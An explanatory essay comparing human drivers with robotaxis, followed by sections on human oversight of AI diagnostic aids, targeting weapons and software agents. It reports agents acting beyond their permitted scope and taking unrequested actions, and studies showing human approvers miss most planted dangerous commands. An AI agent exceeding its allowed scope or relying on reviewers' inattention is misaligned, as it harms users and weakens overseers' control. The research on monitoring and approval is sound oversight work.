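Litman expects robotaxis to eventually cost $0.50 to $1.00 a mile, compared with $1.50 to $3.00 for a taxi with a driver. He disputes much lower estimates, which he says leave out things like vandalism, empty miles and profit. Cleaning alone could add between 33 cents and $2 to each trip, if a car needs it every 5 to 15 trips at $5 to $10 each time.

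Tesla's long-run target for the Cybercab is 20 cents a mile. In September 2026, passengers in Austin were paying about $1.50 to $2 a mile, roughly eight to ten times the target, according to 凤凰网. A reviewer who visited in November estimated $2.50 a mile and found that some $13 rides would have cost $10 more with Uber (T3's *I rode in Cybercab and now think Waymo's days could be numbered*). Tesla's costs can't be inferred from these fares, because it may be charging less than the rides cost to attract customers. Even if costs fall, fares may not fall as much. Lee Kwok Hao, in *Will driverless cars make ride-hailing cheaper in Singapore?*, warns that passengers in Singapore may not get the dramatic reductions they expect.

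### Mixed fleets and the split between Waymo and Uber

Uber has a commercial interest in mixed fleets. It sold its self-driving unit in 2020 and now earns money by connecting passengers with drivers and with other companies' robotaxis, a service that a robotaxi company with a popular app of its own doesn't need.

Some of Uber's evidence reflects that interest. Uber says that in Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix, where robotaxis shared its app with drivers, trips increased and drivers' earnings "stayed consistent", and contrasts this with falling earnings in San Francisco and Los Angeles. The paper gives no earnings figures, and the cities also differ in other ways, such as how many robotaxis they have. The peak-demand argument is more convincing because anyone can check the arithmetic.

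Quartz's *Uber and Waymo bring robotaxis to another U.S. city* describes how the mixed service started in Atlanta. A passenger matched with a Waymo could accept it or switch to a human driver, and fares were similar to those for an ordinary Uber. Uber handled charging, cleaning and maintenance, while Waymo supplied the driving system and monitored the cars.

Waymo and Uber's partnership has gone badly. The companies ended their smaller arrangement in Phoenix in May 2026, as Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years*. Waymo will move to its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028, but hundreds of its cars will stay on Uber until at least May, when the contract ends, according to Infobae. Waymo says customers want a more consistent way to get a driverless car. Uber offered to add a separate robotaxi option, but Waymo reportedly declined, according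 to InsideEVs.

Press reports collected by Infobae suggest other reasons. Waymo complained about the cleanliness of its cars and how Uber routed them. In May, dozens of empty Waymos blocked a dead-end street in Atlanta, and Waymo blamed Uber's routing technology. Uber objected that the cars suddenly went out of service in bad weather, and it called the financial terms unsustainable.

The split is evidence against Uber's idea that one company should coordinate both kinds of ride, but only weak evidence against having both in a city, because passengers can use both apps. In the invented city above, Waymo could buy just the 100 cars that would stay busy all day. Passengers it couldn't serve at rush hour would open Uber. Waymo would get the profitable steady trips, and Uber would have to find enough drivers for the peaks without those trips to offer them.

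Uber's complaint about the weather also supports its wider argument. If driverless cars stop in a storm, a city with no human drivers left has no ride service until the cars start again.

### Who answers for the car

When a person drives, police know whom to ticket and a victim's lawyer knows whom to sue first. For driverless cars, lawmakers have had to decide who is legally responsible in the driver's place. Firlej and Taeihagh found that by 2018 the US Department of Transportation no longer assumed that a vehicle needed human control, while many states still did, and some required safety drivers.

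California and the United Kingdom have since taken different approaches. The UK column describes the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 and an earlier 2018 act on insurance.

| | California | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The Department of Motor Vehicles approves the cars; the Public Utilities Commission approves passenger service | The government authorizes the car and licenses the operator |
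| Traffic violations with nobody in the driver's seat | Since July 2026, police can send a notice to the company, which must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles | Regulators can penalize the company responsible for the car's driving |
| Compensation after a crash | Victims rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law | The car's insurer pays first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault |
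| Status | In force | The government planned full operation for the second half of 2027 |

California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and opening to the public, so a company can run a large service and still be at an early permit stage. Tesla's robotaxis cover much of the San Francisco Bay Area, but all of its California cars have safety drivers, according to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*. The state's main power over a company is control of its permit, as it showed when it banned Waymo from freeways, while a police notice carries no fine for the company.

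The British act settles more questions in advance. Each authorized car must have a company that is legally responsible for how it drives. A person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself. If nobody is in the driver's seat, a licensed operator must oversee the trip. The cars must be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver meets. Until the full system is in operation, companies depend on trials and pilot permits, so Britain doesn't yet have a large driverless service despite its clear law.

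The legal premise is weakening because lawmakers are filling the gap. In August 2026 a draft revision of China's road traffic law made companies responsible for violations by driverless cars, according to 虎嗅网's *一台没有方向盘的车，撞上了一群靠方向盘吃饭的人* (2026). Having an obvious person to blame also has drawbacks, as the Tempe case showed when prosecutors charged only the safety driver. The British model makes the company that can fix the fault responsible for it.

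### The record of past forecasts

Litman collects several dated forecasts of driverless cars. He thinks most of the optimistic ones came from people with a financial interest in the industry, who expected cars to change as quickly as phones and digital cameras.

| Year | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, said his son would never need a driver's license, because self-driving would be everywhere by 2019 | Wrong |
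| 2016 | Huei Peng, who directed a mobility research center in Michigan, said it "may be decades" before a car can drive itself safely at any speed, on any road, in any weather | Holding up |
| 2017 | Kok and colleagues, at a think tank called RethinkX, said driverless electric fleets would provide 95% of US passenger miles by 2030, within ten years of regulatory approval | Far behind |
| 2017 | Raquel Urtasun, who led a self-driving lab at Uber, said cars for "a small set of roads" were fairly close, but nobody had a system that worked everywhere | Right |
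| 2019 | Urmson predicted "hundreds or maybe thousands" of self-driving vehicles on the road within five years | About right |

The world had about 8,000 commercial robotaxis at the end of 2025, more than double the number a year earlier, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by Salvador (2026) in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*. That means there were fewer than about 4,000 at the end of 2024, which fits Urmson's second forecast, made four years after his famously mistaken first one.

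Most of the forecasts that failed predicted driverless cars everywhere. More accurate forecasts distinguished driving in limited areas from driving anywhere, and that distinction still holds. IEA's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that driverless taxis operate commercially in more than 20 cities, but cars that can drive themselves everywhere are "not currently in sight".

Skeptics have also been wrong. In January 2015, Mobility Lab reported Litman's forecast under the headline *Fully Driverless Cars Will Be Ready in 2060, Report Finds*. Paid driverless rides arrived decades before 2060. Waymo went from 50,000 rides a week in May 2024 to more than 100,000 a few months later, according to Silicon UK's *Uber To Offer Waymo Robotaxi Rides In Austin, Atlanta*. It gave more than 250,000 a week by June 2025 and more than 500,000 by October 2026. In April 2026, when Waymo was giving well over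 400,000 rides a week, Litman still described the 2020s as a decade of "development and testing" and put autonomous vehicles at 0% of travel.

That 0% is correct when rounded. In February Waymo's cars drove about four million miles a week, while Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounted for less than one mile in 10,000. The description of the decade is wrong, though, because hundreds of thousands of people a week were paying for the service. Litman went wrong partly by tying most of the benefits to level 5, including traveling empty to pick someone up, which Waymo's cars do at level 4.

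Waymo's growth is impressive, but it looks steady rather than accelerating. Its weekly rides rose by about 15,000 a month between May 2024 and June 2025, and at about the same rate from then until October 2026. These estimates are rough because the company gives only round minimums. In October it still hoped to reach a million rides a week by the end of the year, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown*. News reports in early December still gave the figure as more than 500,000, so Waymo will probably miss this date too.

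New forecasts warrant the same caution. ITWeb's *Robotaxi market accelerates towards $159bn* reports that the research firm Berg Insight expects the world's robotaxi fleet to grow from 6,500 at the end of 2025 to 1.53 million by 2036, about a 235-fold increase in 11 years. Forecasters also disagree on how many robotaxis there are now, since Berg Insight's starting figure is well below the IEA's 8,000.

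### Realistic today and realistic for good

For most places today, the argument for human drivers is sound. A town that needs rides next winter can't rely on a company that has no cars, depot or permit there. But most of the argument's premises are temporary. Companies can buy cars, lawmakers can assign responsibility, and delayed technology can still arrive. Surprises and peaks in demand are more lasting reasons to keep people involved, though remote staff can handle many surprises, and cheaper cars would lower the cost of owning extra vehicles for rush hour.

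Human drivers also have a lasting disadvantage because every ride takes up someone's time. If a driver needs $25 an hour and completes two trips an hour, each trip costs $12.50 plus the cost of the car. Better matching software can cut her waiting time, but she can still drive only one car. If wages rise elsewhere, her pay has to rise too, or she will take another job. A remote assistant's pay is spread over many cars, and that number can grow as the software needs less help.

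In China, any saving from replacing a driver's electric car with Tesla's Cybercab would have to come from not paying the driver. Tesla's target for the Cybercab is about 0.84 yuan per kilometer, which covers only electricity, depreciation, insurance and repairs. In 虎嗅网's breakdown, those four items cost a Chinese driver 0.70 yuan, so the Cybercab would be no cheaper to run even if Tesla met its target. 虎嗅网 puts drivers' total expenses at 0.9 to 1 yuan, but that is higher than Tesla's target only because it includes about 0.25 yuan in commission to the app company.

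The case for robotaxis is therefore strongest where wages are high. In many Chinese cities, drivers are plentiful and short of work. Ride-hailing drivers in Shenzhen average about 13 orders a day, according to 虎嗅网, but need 18 to 20 to break even, so a shortage of drivers isn't limiting the number of rides there. Baidu's robotaxis in the city still get more use out of each car, averaging 23 orders a day.

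Robotaxis also need human labor, which could limit how cheap they become. Tesla has tried to reduce this labor by designing the Cybercab to charge wirelessly and by letting staff remotely close a door that a passenger leaves open. Cleaning and repairs are harder to automate. Kaplan and colleagues doubt that remote assistance will ever disappear, though they expect each assistant to cover more cars as the technology improves.

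How long drivers remain the realistic choice matters more for long-term decisions. A transport authority signing a two-year contract for late-night rides can safely assume that people will do most of the driving, but it shouldn't assume this when deciding whether to build a parking garage that will last fifty years.

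## How far the comparison carries over to other AI systems

Ride-hailing makes the two designs easy to compare because driving has four features that a lot of other work lacks. Its operating domain is bounded, so a company can start in one part of one city. A car in trouble can usually stop safely by parking. Errors are usually visible, since people notice a collision or a blocked street within minutes. Driving decisions also come too fast for anyone outside the car to approve them, so either a person drives or the software does.

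Slower work leaves time for a person to approve each action, and the other features vary too.

| | Robotaxi | Diagnostic aid | Weapon that selects targets | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Mostly fixed on a map | Certain scans and patients | A set area and kind of target, which an enemy will try to exploit | Often whatever the user's account can reach |
| Safe stop | Park | Show no result | Hold fire, unless someone is attacking | Stop working, though sent messages stay sent |
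| Visible errors | Usually, within minutes | Often not for years | Sometimes never | Some at once, others never |
| Time for approval | None | Minutes to days | Seconds to hours | No deadline, but many requests |

### A diagnostic aid for physicians

Some software marks suspicious areas on a medical scan. A physician looks at the scan and the marks, then decides what to tell the patient and whether to order more tests. She usually has minutes to decide, or days if she wants a colleague's opinion. If she is absent, the reading is delayed, which is safe for most patients but not for someone with bleeding in the brain. She can read the scan without the software, so this is an AI-in-the-loop system.

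Natarajan and colleagues divide medical work further. In their examples, software detects early Alzheimer's disease from data such as brain scans, while the physician chooses a treatment plan and adapts it to the patient. The physician still depends on the software, because they can't choose a treatment for a disease it failed to detect.

Cases that both the software and the human reviewer miss are hard to detect. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, five of whom have cancer, and the software and the physician both miss one of the five. If there are no false alarms, they send 996 people home, and nobody has a reason to look at those scans again. If a second physician rereads 100 of them at random, the chance of including the missed case is only about 10%. A robotaxi company usually learns about a crash the same day, but to find missed cancers a hospital has to follow patients for years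 or pay for many second readings.

### A weapon that selects targets

With a person in the loop, the weapon proposes a target and an operator authorizes the strike. A crew watching a building through a drone's camera might have hours to decide, but the crew of a ship under attack has much less time. A missile flying at 300 meters per second and detected 24 kilometers away reaches the ship in 80 seconds, and the crew's own missile needs part of that time to intercept it.

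Navies deal with this by making some decisions in advance. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes the Aegis system on American warships. Before each deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews the mission and prepares packages of partly and fully automated behavior, which the captain can then activate. The board has much longer to decide what the software may do about a missile than the captain, who may have only seconds to respond to one.

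A weapon that needs authorization holds fire if its operator is absent. That protects anyone it might have hit by mistake, but it could be fatal for the crew of a ship under attack. A taxi that parks when its operator is absent may annoy people, but it rarely leaves its passengers defenseless.

The US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons includes a rule similar to a robotaxi's request for help. As Firlej and Taeihagh explain, a weapon that can't complete an engagement as its operator intended should either seek more input from the operator or end the engagement. As with a robotaxi, a mistake the software hasn't detected won't trigger a request, and a mistaken strike may even look like a success on the operator's screen.

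Weapons also face enemies who will look for ways to make the software misclassify a target, whereas few people on the road try to fool a robotaxi. Even without deception, a training exercise can look like a war, as Feldman and colleagues point out. They also cite too much trust in automation as a factor in friendly-fire losses involving Patriot missiles in Iraq.

They expect competition for speed to push people out of the loop, first into supervising and then into standing by with a kill switch, unless a treaty prevents it. The prediction is convincing for missile defense, where a slow decision can lose the ship, but less so for a strike on a building when the decision can wait a day.

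### A software agent that edits files and sends messages

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by running commands, editing files or sending email. With a person in the loop, the agent pauses before an action until the user approves or refuses it. The user can take an hour to answer, and if nobody answers, the worst result is usually a half-finished job. Approval should therefore work much better for an agent than it could in a car.

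The operating domain is a bigger problem. In 2026 agents sometimes acted outside their permitted scope, so a limit that exists only in an agent's instructions can't confine it the way a service boundary confines a robotaxi. A company can block an agent's access to a folder or an account, but many limits depend on what the user meant. For example, an agent with permission to send email can send the right attachment to the wrong person.

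Many actions are also reversible, since programmers keep old versions of their files. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million actions by the company's customers' agents. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way. Both figures are rough, because Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the actions and the company could not see all of its customers' systems.

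At a rate of 0.8%, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action (1 − 0.992^100), if such actions were spread evenly and independently. In practice they probably cluster in certain jobs, such as answering customers' email.

Anthropic also studied users of Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.) With experience, users moved from being in the loop, where they approve actions beforehand, to being on the loop, where they step in when needed.

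Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible for a typical turn, which lasts about 45 seconds, but less so for the longest turns, which ran for more than 45 minutes. Interruptions also reflect only the problems that users noticed, and 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

### Whether users check what they approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of requests were harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. A better test is to plant a request that anyone paying attention should refuse.

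Anthropic tested how often people refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check that uses a model to block risky actions stopped 89% of them. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, much as people monitoring other machines become less attentive.

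The published totals are enough to work out how often the testers and the check caught the same commands.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Check blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

Requiring every command to pass both the check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. The testers added so little because they nearly always missed what the check missed.

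There are two reasons to discount this result. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, although a drop from 17% to 5% within a session is hard to explain by low stakes alone. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and used the result to justify making the automated check the default for many customers. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

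People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants, who worked outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who had to decide on every action approved those seven actions 40% of the time. The share falls to 32% without a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people approved and many would probably welcome.

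The two experiments used different kinds of bad action, so their rates aren't directly comparable. Still, Yan used only 18 requests, which described the consequences in plain language. More than a third were for something the user hadn't asked for, so people got regular practice at refusing, whereas a programmer may see hundreds of harmless commands before a bad one.

Yan also let a second group set rules in advance of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. Overall, this group blocked about 40% of unrequested actions, compared with 60% for people who decided on every action. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel that the risky part was over, but the experiment can't show that.

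For a third group, a model reviewed the actions first. It sent all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. If the software had blocked the actions it flagged instead of asking about them, it would have stopped all seven, along with three of the 11 actions that the task required. Letting people decide allowed some of those required actions through, but also many unrequested ones.

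Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share among other developers was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Counting developers who approve at least one type of action without close review may make the problem sound worse than it is. For any single type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. A developer who approves web searches without close review but reads every deletion command is being sensible. More worryingly, developers who knew of security incidents or bad practices involving agents were more likely to approve something without close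 review (70%, compared with 43% of other developers). This difference held after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents.

Some requests are also impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports involving agents and users' files. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

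People seem to use more judgment when they can understand what they are approving. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans may need changes more often, but they also give users something meaningful to disagree with. Asking users to approve one plan and a few irreversible steps probably protects them better than asking them to approve 200 commands.

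*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) suggests that if people repeatedly approve similar actions, it may be safe to automate them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, warns against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because they may reflect fatigue. Anthropic's test supports the warning. Repeated approvals from someone who has stopped reading the requests are not evidence that the action is safe.

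### Requiring a person by law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output, stop it, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. The rule was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments that took effect on July 27 delayed most obligations for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

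Article 14 will now apply from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and biometrics. It will apply from August 2, 2028, to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Of the three cases here, the rule is most likely to cover the diagnostic aid. The act excludes military systems, and an agent doesn't become high-risk just because it can edit files.

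Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that the policies legitimize flawed systems, because an agency can point to the person overseeing the algorithm instead of defending the algorithm itself. Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it is appropriate and that evidence supports the plan for oversight, and then to submit both to public review.

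The 2026 experiments support Green's first claim for software agents. They also give some support to his second. Yan's participants felt about equally in control under all three designs, even though one blocked far fewer unrequested actions, so feeling in control is poor evidence of having control. Green's charge is less fair to the AI Act as a whole, which also requires risk management and accuracy, so a company can't comply just by having a person monitor the system.

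The American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price accept much of this criticism but want lawmakers to design the person's role better. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), they argue that a law should specify what the person is there to do, such as correct errors, explain decisions to the people affected, take responsibility, or slow the process down. They also argue that regulators should treat the person and the machine as one system.

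An official who explains why the state refused a benefit needs time and the authority to reverse the decision, while someone who catches rare errors needs practice. A regulator could test the error-catchers by planting errors, as Anthropic did. Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do but doesn't set a share of errors they must catch. Giving overseers a clear role is more practical than abandoning oversight, but it doesn't fully answer Green. If nobody can do the job well even when the role is clear, the law should restrict the system.

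### Tools and agents

The dispute over whether to keep a person in charge of AI is older than today's agents. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that a research group worried about powerful AI pursuing harmful goals had neglected the difference between an agent and a tool. Google Maps is a tool in his sense because it calculates and displays a good route, and the user decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky suggested that much more capable AI could work the same way, by working out which action would best achieve an aim and reporting it instead of taking it.

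A rideshare driver who follows a map app is using a tool, while a robotaxi is closer to an agent because its software also drives the car. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition favors agents. An agent doesn't have to wait for a person to act on its advice, so a company that uses one can work faster and more cheaply. Branwen also thought agents would become more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose which data to gather and which calculations to run.

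Coding software has mostly moved in the direction Branwen predicted. Surveys cited by Wu and colleagues found that 31% of developers used agents in 2025 and 59% in April 2026, though the second survey was smaller. Anthropic says business customers who use the automated check instead of approvals complete about 25% more code changes. Part of that gap may be because more productive teams adopted the check first, but waiting for approvals clearly takes time.

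Branwen predicts what companies will do, but his argument doesn't show that removing the person is safe. Karnofsky's design still makes sense where a mistake is permanent and there is time to think, as when a physician chooses a treatment. It protects people less when they accept the tool's advice without reading it, because the tool then works like a slow agent.

Competition also puts less pressure on companies to remove the human when they all have to follow the same rule. A hospital supplier that keeps a physician in charge is at no disadvantage to a rival that must do the same. This works only where the law applies, and in an arms race between countries, no regulator can enforce the rule on both sides.
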